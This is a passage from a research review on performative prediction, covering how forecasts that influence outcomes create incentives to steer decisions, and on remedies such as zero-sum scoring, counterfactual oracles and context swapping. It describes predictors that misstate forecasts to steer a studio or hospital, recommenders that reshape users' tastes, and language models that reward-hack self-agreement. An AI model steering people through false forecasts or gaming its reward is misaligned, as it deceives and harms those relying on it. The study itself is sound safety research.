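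The formula also implies that, under the quadratic score, the best forecast misses by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the outcome's probability by more than a quarter of a point, the error cannot exceed 12.5 points. Under the log score, the limit is about 5.6 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits in simulations with a straight-line response, the model used for the jazz listener. For slopes up to one half, the largest errors matched the limit exactly, reaching 25 points at a slope of one half. At steeper slopes, where the forecast has more influence, the errors shrank. At a slope of 0.9, announcing 100% for an evenly balanced event makes it 95% likely, so the forecast moves the probability by 45 points but misses by only five. A small error is therefore weak evidence that a predictor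 did not influence the outcome.

### Two outcomes and three

For a yes/no event, the formula suggests that the designer can keep the forecast close to the truth by choosing a rule whose curve has a small slope compared with its curvature. An exponential curve has this property everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use one to prove that the designer can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast.

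Such a rule is far more sensitive to errors at some probabilities than at others. Suppose the outcome moves by at most a quarter of a point per point of forecast, and the designer wants errors below one point. The exponential rule this requires penalizes a small misstatement near 75% about 270,000 times as heavily as the same misstatement near 25%. A model trained on this rule might learn little about events in the lower range, and nobody would pay a human expert on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds audits to the model of yes/no forecasting and constructs simple rules that discourage manipulation.

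With three outcomes, even the impractical solution no longer works. For every proper scoring rule, outcomes can respond to forecasts in a way that makes the best-scoring forecast wrong by more than a fixed amount. When forecasts have only weak influence, this amount grows at least in proportion to that influence.

The proof treats a three-outcome forecast as a point in a triangle and the honest score as the height of a surface above it. With two outcomes, an expert can misstate only along a single line. With three, the expert can also misstate along a contour, where the honest score stays the same. This loses the expert little score wherever the contour is nearly straight, and no surface over a triangle has contours that bend sharply everywhere. The expert gains if people respond to the misstatement in a way that moves the true probabilities toward a higher honest score. In a three-way election,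 for instance, a forecaster might exaggerate the second candidate's lead over the third, and frightened voters might then make the first candidate's victory almost certain.

These proofs concern the worst case. To see what is typical, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes and searched for the forecast with the best quadratic score for each. They stopped 52 searches that had not finished within two minutes, leaving 948 runs. The average inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the resulting ones, was 0.100. A forecast that is seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another has about this inaccuracy. The inaccuracy was below 0.042 in a quarter of the runs and above 0.138 in another quarter.

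Inaccuracy correlated more with how uneven the self-consistent forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). This fits the formula, since steering gains more where the honest-score curve is steeper. But the random responses were not modelled on any real audience, and most were strong, so the average of 0.100 doesn't indicate how wrong a real forecaster would be. It does show that sizeable errors don't require a specially constructed response.

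### Forecasts that guide a choice

Often a forecast affects the outcome only because someone uses it to make a decision. The decision-maker can then ask for conditional forecasts, one for each option. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct conditional forecast always exists, because the true probability given a decision doesn't depend on the forecast. Their proof assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Even then, the correct forecast may not get the highest score.

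Othman and Sandholm showed the problem in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells using log scores. Imagine a studio that can afford to make one film and wants a hit. The first script has a 50% chance of becoming one, and the second has a 25% chance. An honest analyst says so, the studio makes the first film, and the analyst's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. Suppose the analyst instead gives the first script a 20% chance and the second its true 25%. The studio makes the second film, and the expected score rises to

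0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The studio has halved its chance of a hit. It will never discover the false forecast, because nobody makes the first film. The analyst's forecasts for the films that are made are exactly right, so checking them against results would reveal nothing. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can prevent this if a single expert advises someone who always takes the best-looking option. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for more general responses to forecasts. In one of their examples, a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on one road so that drivers take another road with more predictable traffic.

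Hudson gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As with the pupil near the school's threshold for extra help, no single forecast can be right. The forecast with the lowest squared loss is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care. Its loss is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold. But under the 70% forecast these patients get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

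Now suppose the hospital asks for both conditional forecasts and chooses the treatment with the lower predicted mortality. If the predictor honestly reports 90% mortality without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital provides the extra care and the squared loss is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the extra care, and 70 more patients per hundred die. The loss is then only 0.09, because the 90% forecast is correct and an outcome with a 90% chance is less uncertain than one with a 20% chance.

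### Changing what the expert is paid for

The studio could choose partly at random, for example by making the less promising film one time in ten. It would then divide the analyst's score by the probability of the choice it made, so a score on the less promising film would count ten times over. In expectation, both forecasts would count equally whichever film the analyst favours, so the analyst would gain nothing by steering the choice. But to use this method, the hospital would have to withhold care from some patients it expected to save. Hudson also points out that training a model this way takes a huge amount of data if the probability of choosing a bad option is tiny.

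Another approach is to reward the expert for how well the decision turns out. If the analyst earns a point when the film is a hit, the analyst gains nothing by talking the studio out of the better script. Boeken and colleagues show that the studio can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as it is smaller than the difference in value between the options. This works for a studio that wants hits, but Hudson objects that the decision-maker must write down the value of every outcome. This is known to be hard when the expert is a powerful AI system, which might also find ways to influence how people report their satisfaction.

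Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the irreducible uncertainty from the score. If the expert gives the same forecast f for n similar cases, and the event happens in a fraction h of them, the penalty is

(h − f)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in h. On average, the penalty equals the forecast error alone, so a correct forecast has an average penalty of zero whether the event is a coin toss or almost certain. The method needs at least two comparable cases with the same forecast and the same decision. Hospitals have such cases, but a newspaper covering a single bank does not. The analyst would no longer gain by misreporting, but would not lose either, because the method does not penalize the false forecast for the unmade film.

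### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's own remedy uses at least two predictors and pays each one its ordinary score minus the average score of the others. The scores always add up to zero. The reason this cancels the incentive is visible in the two parts of squared loss. If two predictors forecast f₁ and f₂ for the chosen option, whose true probability is q, the difference between their losses is

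[(f₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(f₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (f₁ − q)² − (f₂ − q)².

Both predictors face the same irreducible uncertainty, so it cancels out when they are compared. Moving the decision-maker to a more predictable option helps both equally, giving neither an advantage.

In the film example, suppose two analysts both know the true chances, and the studio judges each script by the higher of its two forecasts. If one analyst gives the first script 20% and the other gives it 50%, the studio still makes the first film. The dishonest analyst's expected log score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so after the subtraction the dishonest analyst loses 0.22 and the honest one gains 0.22. If both say 20%, the studio makes the second film and both score zero. Either could then gain 0.22 by switching to the truth, so a shared lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium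 the decision-maker takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind have that property, so an incentive for honesty is unlikely to appear by accident.

Competition alone doesn't achieve this. In winner-take-all forecasting contests, forecasters gain by exaggerating, according to the research review in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026). Hudson's predictors are instead rewarded by the margin between their scores, so a bold forecast that loses on average is never worth making.

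Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best. Hudson trained models to forecast the outcomes and deliberately included each forecast's effect on the decision in the training.

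Without zero-sum scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose. Their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Poor forecasts and steering reinforced each other, because the worse a model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by steering the decision-maker away from that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved both for the chosen action and across all eight, and the decision-maker ended up better off.

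In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. One treatment stopped rewarding them for changing the decision. Another scored two slightly different versions of the same model against each other, and this reduced the steering faster and further. The experiments are good evidence that the remedy works on models that already steer. Because Hudson built the reward for steering into the training, they don't show that ordinary training would produce a model that steers. Hudson lists several ways it could, and experiments on learning algorithms address that question more directly.

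The proofs also assume that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose one analyst knows the true chances and a rival, who knows nothing, gives both scripts 50%. If the studio averages their forecasts, an honest forecast from the informed analyst leads it to make the first film, and the analyst earns nothing because the rival's 50% happens to be right for that film. The informed analyst can instead give the first script 10%, which gets the second film made and earns 0.13 from the rival's mistake. The incentive is now to seek outcomes that a rival can't predict, rather than predictable ones. Hudson's experiment with two versions of one model suggests that small disagreements do little harm, but it did not test large differences in knowledge.

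The options must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks which restaurant to choose without specifying the dish, a forecast of a disappointing meal might still affect what the diner orders. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list of options by repeatedly dividing it in half, so the added detail need not make the method impractical.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the forecast's influence altogether. Their counterfactual oracle is an AI system that answers questions, but occasionally, at random, its answer is hidden from everyone. An automated process later scores the hidden answer against the outcome. The system receives no reward when people see its answer, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the system has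 no incentive to influence events in the world where people read its answer, because those events don't affect its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast stayed hidden, the company earned a fixed amount. When investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden earned 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

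Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. A government that asks about future dangers hopes to prevent them, so it wants to know what would happen if nobody acted on the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only in the system's planning model. An investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn needs a different forecast.

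The method also requires an outcome that someone can measure without using the answer. To learn whether a treatment works, doctors must still try it in the cases where the forecast stays hidden. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world shaped by the second one's answer. The system learns only from hidden answers, so it trains more slowly when they are rare.

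### Honest but arbitrary forecasts

Ordinary retraining, which does not reward a model for changing outcomes, is a simpler way to get honest forecasts. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable under retraining exactly when it is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same is true of certain kinds of gradient training, and that a prediction market settles close to a self-consistent forecast when each trader has little weight.

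The procedure's weakness is that it does not favour the better of two self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, repeatedly replacing the forecast with the resulting chance of a run leads to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. A model that starts at 59% calms the depositors, while one that starts at 61% ends up correctly forecasting that a run is likely, because its own forecasts helped make it likely. In the intensive care example, no self-consistent forecast exists, so retraining moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold.

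*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this choice explicitly. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its forecasts. It could still estimate what publishing a given forecast would do. If several forecasts were self-consistent, separate and openly audited code would choose among them, for example based on safety. If none were, the code could choose one that was close to self-consistent. In the bank example, the code could publish 10%.

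Bengio and colleagues also rule out a subtler source of steering. Engineers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest error in live use. Even if each version learned only from fixed data, this selection would favour versions whose forecasts happened to make people more predictable. The proposal therefore allows selection only on the fixed data. Later observations may enter a new dataset for another round of training, so forecasts can still influence future models, but no model gains from that influence. The proposal sets requirements for the predictor but does not yet include a complete working design.

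### Influence by other means

All of these remedies are easier to defend when the predictor can only forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that engineers have sealed the system off so well that its answers are its only effect on the world. If it could also send messages or move money, hiding an answer would not be enough, because its other actions would still affect the outcome used to score the hidden answer.

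Zero-sum scoring could make such actions more attractive. Suppose two predictors both expect a bridge to open on time, and one of them can also place orders with the contractor. It could forecast a delay, cancel a delivery of steel and beat its rival by a wide margin. Subtracting the rival's score removes the gain from making outcomes more predictable for everyone, but a predictor still gains by making outcomes match its own forecast and not its rival's. Bengio and colleagues likewise limit their safety argument to the predictor itself and exclude any system built around it that takes actions.

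## Experiments on whether learning algorithms act on the incentive

Hudson's models learned to steer because their training deliberately counted each forecast's effect on the decision. Most predictors instead learn by fitting stored data on past cases, and nothing a model does during training can change how those cases turned out. This is the strongest reason to expect predictors not to act on an incentive to make outcomes predictable, even when the incentive is large.

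### What training on stored data leaves out

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges a model's parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss. For the jazz listener, whose true chance of choosing jazz is q = αf + (1 − α)b, the average slope of the squared loss on stored outcomes is 2(f − q). The slope is zero when the forecast equals the true chance, so training stops there. If the calculation also counts the listener's response to the forecast, the slope becomes

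2(f − q) + α(1 − 2f).

The added term is the reward for steering. At the honest forecast of 70%, with α = 0.25, it equals −0.1, so a slightly higher forecast would lower the loss. The term is absent when the model trains on stored data, because the recorded outcomes don't depend on the model's forecasts.

Retraining on fresh data does not bring it back, because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed, as happened with the coin.

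Hudson raises this objection and answers with four ways in which a model might come to steer anyway.

One way a model could act on the incentive is by search. It might compare several possible forecasts and output the one with the best expected score, either because engineers built it that way or because it learned to. If its estimates of the score include people's reactions, the search will favour exaggeration. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) examines how far this can go when an agent can act as well as forecast. For example, an agent might have to forecast the final positions of ten hidden switches that start in random positions. It can forecast perfectly either by discovering and remembering all ten positions or by turning every switch off and forecasting "off". Csaky constructs cases in which an agent that minimizes only its final prediction loss overwrites the hidden facts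 and learns nothing about them. Csaky's example for language models is an assistant that makes a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow procedure, without working out what the user wanted. The proof assumes an ideal optimizer that considers every option, so it leaves open whether trained networks search in this way.

Models can also be selected by processes other than gradient descent. One is live testing, which Bengio and colleagues rule out. Customers may also move to the company whose forecasts are right most often, which favours models that happen to make people more predictable.

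A third possibility concerns how a model generalizes to situations unlike its training. Hudson imagines a model trained only on historical data and then used where it knows it can influence the outcome. On historical data, a model that tries to match the outcome and one that tries to get a low loss make identical forecasts, so training cannot favour either, and their forecasts would differ only after deployment.

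Finally, developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating, and the objection does not apply to those at all.

### Forecasting worse now to make the next target easier

Selection was the first of these routes to get a careful experimental test, from Krueger and colleagues in 2020. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because its training hides the incentive, or only because the learner is too weak, too inexperienced or unlucky. To separate these explanations, they built environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code.

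In the test for supervised learning (learning to match known answers), the learner receives no information and at each step makes forecasts ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ of two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden state s is 1, and zero when s is 0. If ŷ₂ is above 0.5, s is 0 at the next step, and otherwise it is 1.

The intended solution is to forecast zero for both numbers. With σ² = 1, the two squared errors then add up to an expected loss of 2 at every step. If the learner instead raises ŷ₂ to just above 0.5, that forecast is off by half a point on average, and the expected loss rises to 2.25. But at the next step y₁ is certain to be zero, and the expected loss falls to 1.25 for as long as the learner keeps ŷ₂ there.

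Gradient descent works against this strategy. The slope of the loss with respect to ŷ₂ averages 2ŷ₂, which always pushes the forecast back towards zero, and it has no term for the variance of y₁ one step later. As expected, learners trained by gradient descent alone passed the test almost every time.

The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning learning algorithms automatically. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The researchers ranked learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. If a learner's ŷ₂ happened to be above 0.5 one step earlier, its y₁ was easier to predict on that last step, so it tended to rank higher, and the copies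 inherited its ŷ₂.

Learners trained this way often failed the test, although the loss function was unchanged. They failed more when the population was large and the interval short. Krueger and colleagues had predicted both effects, since a large population is more likely to contain an exceptional learner and short intervals allow more rounds of copying. Noise in the loss may explain why population size matters. With σ² = 1, an honest learner's loss on a single step has a standard deviation of 2 due to chance, well above the 0.75 by which steering reduces the loss. One comparison between two learners therefore mostly reflects chance, but repeated selection among hundreds can detect the difference.

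### Cooperating with a past self

The second test used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to value only the current round, so a myopic learner should defect. Defection is the desired result because an agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its next situation, as a recommender would if it gave up some accuracy now to make its users easier to predict later.

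Agents without population-based training almost always learned to defect. With it, many cooperated if the population was large enough and the intervals between rankings were short enough. They cooperated even when they were ranked after every round, which is surprising because the ranking then covers no more time than the agents' own training.

The paper explains this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn zero. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the procedure replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round the second agent defects for the first time and earns 0.5, while the original defector now earns −0.5. The best and worst agents are both defectors, so copying one over the other changes nothing. A round later both earn −0.5, less than the cooperators, and the procedure begins to replace them. An agent gains from defecting only in the round after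 it cooperated, so the defectors lose their advantage before they can replace the cooperators.

Krueger and colleagues suspected that two separate mechanisms were involved, and isolated each. To test the effect of a longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer learner that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the interval. The agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

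To test the other mechanism, a correlation between an agent's present policy and its past moves, they used Q-learning with no outer procedure. This algorithm estimates the average reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of the five runs shown in detail, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. When a cooperating agent tried defecting, it earned 0.5, so defection looked better and the agent switched. Further defections then earned −0.5 each, and it switched back. The two estimates stayed close, at around −0.07, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

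This result is weaker than it first appears. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 failed. More importantly, the agents always learned to defect unless each began with one artificial memory of a bad defection and in the situation that follows cooperation. The experiment shows that giving the future zero weight does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary Q-learner would fail in this way.

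Later work has used myopia as a safety measure. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. The agent can still act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent gains nothing from a multi-step strategy whose purpose the overseer cannot see. It can still exploit flaws in the reward within a single step, which *MONA* describes as an easier problem. The results with population-based training suggest that engineers could reintroduce the incentive this training removes if they trained several such agents and kept the one with the best long-run results.

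### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel in separate copies of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that sacrifices accuracy to make its environment easier therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner to arrive. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner revisits a copy before the next ranking.

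In ordinary population-based training, a learner that makes its environment easier to predict outranks its rivals because only it benefits from the change. Context swapping moves learners between environments, so a rival gets the benefit instead. Hudson's zero-sum scoring relies on a related principle.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten ranked after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent that used swapping cooperated most of the time.

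### A simulated news service

The unit tests do not simulate people. Krueger and colleagues therefore simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article to see whether the same training methods would matter for recommendation.

At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the top article. This represents people choosing services that suit them. Their interest in that type of article also rises, and their other interests shrink to compensate. This represents the finding that people who have seen a false news story once are more likely to believe it later.

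A recommender can make clicks more predictable by changing what its users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict. In the second case, its accuracy improves even if the remaining users haven't changed.

The recommender was a small neural network that gradient descent trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, and used the same random seed for both runs in each pair. The population-based training used here copied the more accurate networks every ten steps but did not vary their settings.

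With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The mix typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Some of this would happen with any recommender, because the simulation changes users whatever they see. A more accurate recommender might also change users faster because it learned their tastes sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at equal accuracy. The learners under selection changed users less than the others did when accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was above that. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

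Context swapping did not help here. It made learning harder for the recommenders without selection and had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under selection. The paper describes it as unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the service diverge, so a recommender that suits one set of users may not suit the next.

That explanation is plausible, but the failure of swapping also weakens the case that selection for steering caused the extra drift. With 20 learners and a ranking every ten steps, no learner stayed with the users it had changed, so swapping should have removed much of any reward for making its own users easier to predict. The drifting copies may have disrupted the remedy, or copying successful networks may have increased drift for some other reason, such as more concentrated recommendations. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The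 paper also reports that the main pattern depended on the settings, and that it held when the initial mix of users was nearly even and the mix changed faster than individual interests.

Simulations like these are good for comparing training methods because the environment and the loss stay the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the training. A single clear failure also refutes the claim that a learner with a myopic loss will always behave myopically. But the size of the effect depends on the numbers the designers chose. In the supervised test, one forecast above 0.5 removes all of another target's variance. By contrast, a service with weak influence and no lasting effect on habits would gain so little from exaggerating its forecasts that ranking its models on small samples would mostly select models that scored well by chance.

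A company could begin by measuring whether its own forecasts have any influence. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes assigning forecasts to cases at random before building a model, then comparing the outcomes. In the simplest case, where only the forecast affects the outcome, let a₀ and a₁ be the chances of the outcome under the two possible forecasts. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

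3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²].

If one forecast leads to the outcome 70% of the time and the other 75%, the expected difference just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance with about 610 cases per group. For 70% and 71%, it takes about 16,000. A reliable test would need more. A hospital might never have enough cases, and might have good reason not to assign forecasts at random. Even a clear result would show only that outcomes respond to forecasts. To find out whether training exploits that response, the company would have to compare training methods on real users, as Krueger and colleagues did on simulated ones.

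### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Some researchers have rewarded predictability directly, which removes the uncertainty about whether training reveals the incentive. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents only for reaching situations they already expected. Each agent keeps a statistical model of the situations it has met in the current episode. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the new situation, which is the log score from the previous section. The agent can raise this score by acting, which an ordinary forecaster cannot do.

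In the video game Tetris, where falling blocks fill the board unless the player completes rows, the agent learned nearly perfect play without any reward for winning. A board that stays almost empty looks much the same from one moment to the next. In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty instead piled up new patterns of blocks and jumped off the cliff.

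These agents could also accept more surprise now for less later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, a safe room lay beyond doors that changed position in every episode. The agent learned to search for the doors, although searching was more surprising than staying put, but only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploration. The reward had favoured the safe room from the beginning, so the incentive was present and revealed before the agent found the room and began to act on it.

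Avoiding surprise was useful because these worlds were full of threats. Berseth and colleagues point out that in a static environment, an agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprise. The orderly state an agent produces also depends on what it observes and what it expects at the start, not just on the goal of low surprise. When the researchers filled an agent's memory with pictures of a chosen Tetris pattern, such as a checkerboard, it arranged the blocks to resemble that pattern.

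*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds a reward for low surprise to the usual reward of an energy-pricing agent. The paper states that minimizing the agent's surprise is equivalent to minimizing the day-to-day change in people's energy use. The designers wanted this because they thought stable habits would be easier on people than an unstable system and might make learning easier for the agent. Predictable human behaviour is an explicit goal here, so no hidden incentive is needed to produce it.

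A related method rewards an agent for making its own path easy to forecast. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) subtract a penalty from the ordinary reward. The penalty is proportional to the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next situation once the past is known. They hoped to make robots safer around people.

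On a simulated highway, cars trained with the strongest penalty for unpredictability drove about 10% slower than cars trained by the same basic method without it, and they stopped overtaking. Their episodes lasted about a fifth longer and earned more total reward, but they earned less per step because the task rewarded speed. At a roundabout, the penalty instead led cars to keep up a constant high speed to get through quickly, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty.

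Jarne Ornia and colleagues also explain how their goal differs from SMiRL's. An agent that moves back and forth between two places visits both equally often, so its history is varied even though its next move is almost certain. A listener who alternates between jazz and classical music every evening has broader habits than one who plays only jazz, but is just as predictable to a service that records what was played the evening before. A predictor that uses a person's history therefore has less incentive to narrow that person's tastes than one that uses only overall averages.

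These experiments show that current learning methods can find ways to make the world more predictable when training rewards it, including ways that do worse at first. The experiments do not address the stored-data objection, because their designers built the reward for changing the world into the training.

### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

The closest recent experiments on language models trained them without giving them correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a model mathematics problems and sampled 32 answers to each. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every response that agreed with it, so the model was in effect predicting an outcome that its own answers determined.

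The method works at first because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. At its best, it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate test problems with each of three training sets. On two of the sets, it matched training with the real answers. On the third and hardest set, the model's performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at about three-quarters of what training with the real answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply.

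The reward jumped as accuracy on the test problems collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward depends only on agreement among the model's answers, so a model that always gives the same answer receives the maximum reward. Learning mathematics and giving more uniform answers had both raised the reward early in training, but uniformity was the easier way to raise it further. The researchers suggest checking the model against a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training before accuracy declines.

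Other experiments suggest that this result was not specific to one set-up. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a different model as it trained on problems from a mathematics competition. The share of responses that matched the majority rose much faster when the model was trained on majority votes than when it was trained on the real answers, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two families of models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Models whose earlier training had covered the subject well could keep improving with rewards derived from their own outputs, while those without that background quickly reached the maximum training reward and generalized poorly. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

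These collapses are relevant to the stored-data objection because the majority answer was as fixed during each update as any stored outcome. Yet each update made the common answer more common, which made the next majority larger, and training included no correct answers to counteract this. In the coin example, by contrast, retraining stopped at 75% because the coin had its own bias. Repeated training on fixed targets can therefore end in extreme predictability when the targets come almost entirely from the model. However, these experiments made the model's own output predictable, not people's behaviour. People have habits and interests that don't come from a recommender, and the experiments explicitly rewarded agreement, which a recommender's loss on recorded clicks does not.

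*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary form of training in which a model forecasts outcomes it also influences. One language model carries out tasks, such as simulated science experiments, and learns to forecast its own next several actions. The researchers collect runs from the current model and train it to forecast using only the successful runs, which stay fixed during the update. The forecasting loss therefore does not reward the model for making its future actions easier to predict.

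But the same parameters produce the forecasts and the actions, so training one also changes the other. Yu and colleagues intend this, and on the science tasks the model learned up to twice as efficiently as with a standard method. Training on forecasts could also make the model act more predictably, which would lower its forecasting loss on later runs even though no gradient had rewarded the change. One could check for this by testing the updated forecaster on the old runs as well as the new ones. The actions in the old runs are fixed, so any improvement on them must come from better forecasting.

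## Simulated recommenders whose users' tastes can change

Companies usually train recommenders to get clicks or watch time, with accurate forecasts only a means to that end, but these systems can still gain from predictable users. Suppose a video service suggests one of two videos. A user wants the first with probability q and the second otherwise, and clicks only if the service suggests the one they want. The service does best by always suggesting the video the user is more likely to want, which gets a click with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If the user's taste for the first video strengthens so that q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the click rate rises from 60% to 90%, and the irreducible uncertainty about which video the user wants, q(1 − q), falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

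Increasing clicks can also make users harder to predict. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but has no value to the service. If a user's click rate rises from 10% to 50%, the service gets five times as many clicks, but the irreducible uncertainty about each click, measured as variance, rises from 0.09 to 0.25. A recommender trained for clicks therefore has an incentive to make users easy to satisfy, which often but not always makes them easier to predict.

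A recommender can also gain without changing anyone's taste, by keeping only the users who are easy to satisfy. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size, whose users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. Both groups like about 80% of the items in one category. In the other category, one group likes 95% of the items and the other likes 10%. A myopic recommender chooses the first category and gets about 4.0 successful recommendations per user. A recommender that plans ahead chooses the second. It loses almost all of one group at once, but the other group stays long enough to raise the average to 9.55.

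### A recommender that plans ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a recommender would learn to change users' tastes if doing so increased engagement. In the simulation, each user's taste and each item are directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one.

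Users tend to pick items close to their taste, but users with some tastes choose more consistently than others. Carroll and colleagues built in this difference to create an incentive to make users more predictable. Choices are most consistent for tastes at 270 degrees, with a second, much weaker peak at 80 degrees. If offered an even mix of all items, a user at 270 degrees would have an average engagement of about 0.86, and a user at 80 degrees about 0.45.

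The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users expect future recommendations to resemble the most common type of content in the latest ones. They tend to adopt tastes that this content would satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have. A recommender can therefore change users' tastes through what it shows them.

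All users began with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning method to train a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one, which counted each step's engagement 99% as much as the previous step's. They also trained a penalized version of each. The table shows total engagement, along with scores for the same chosen items based on the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

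| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
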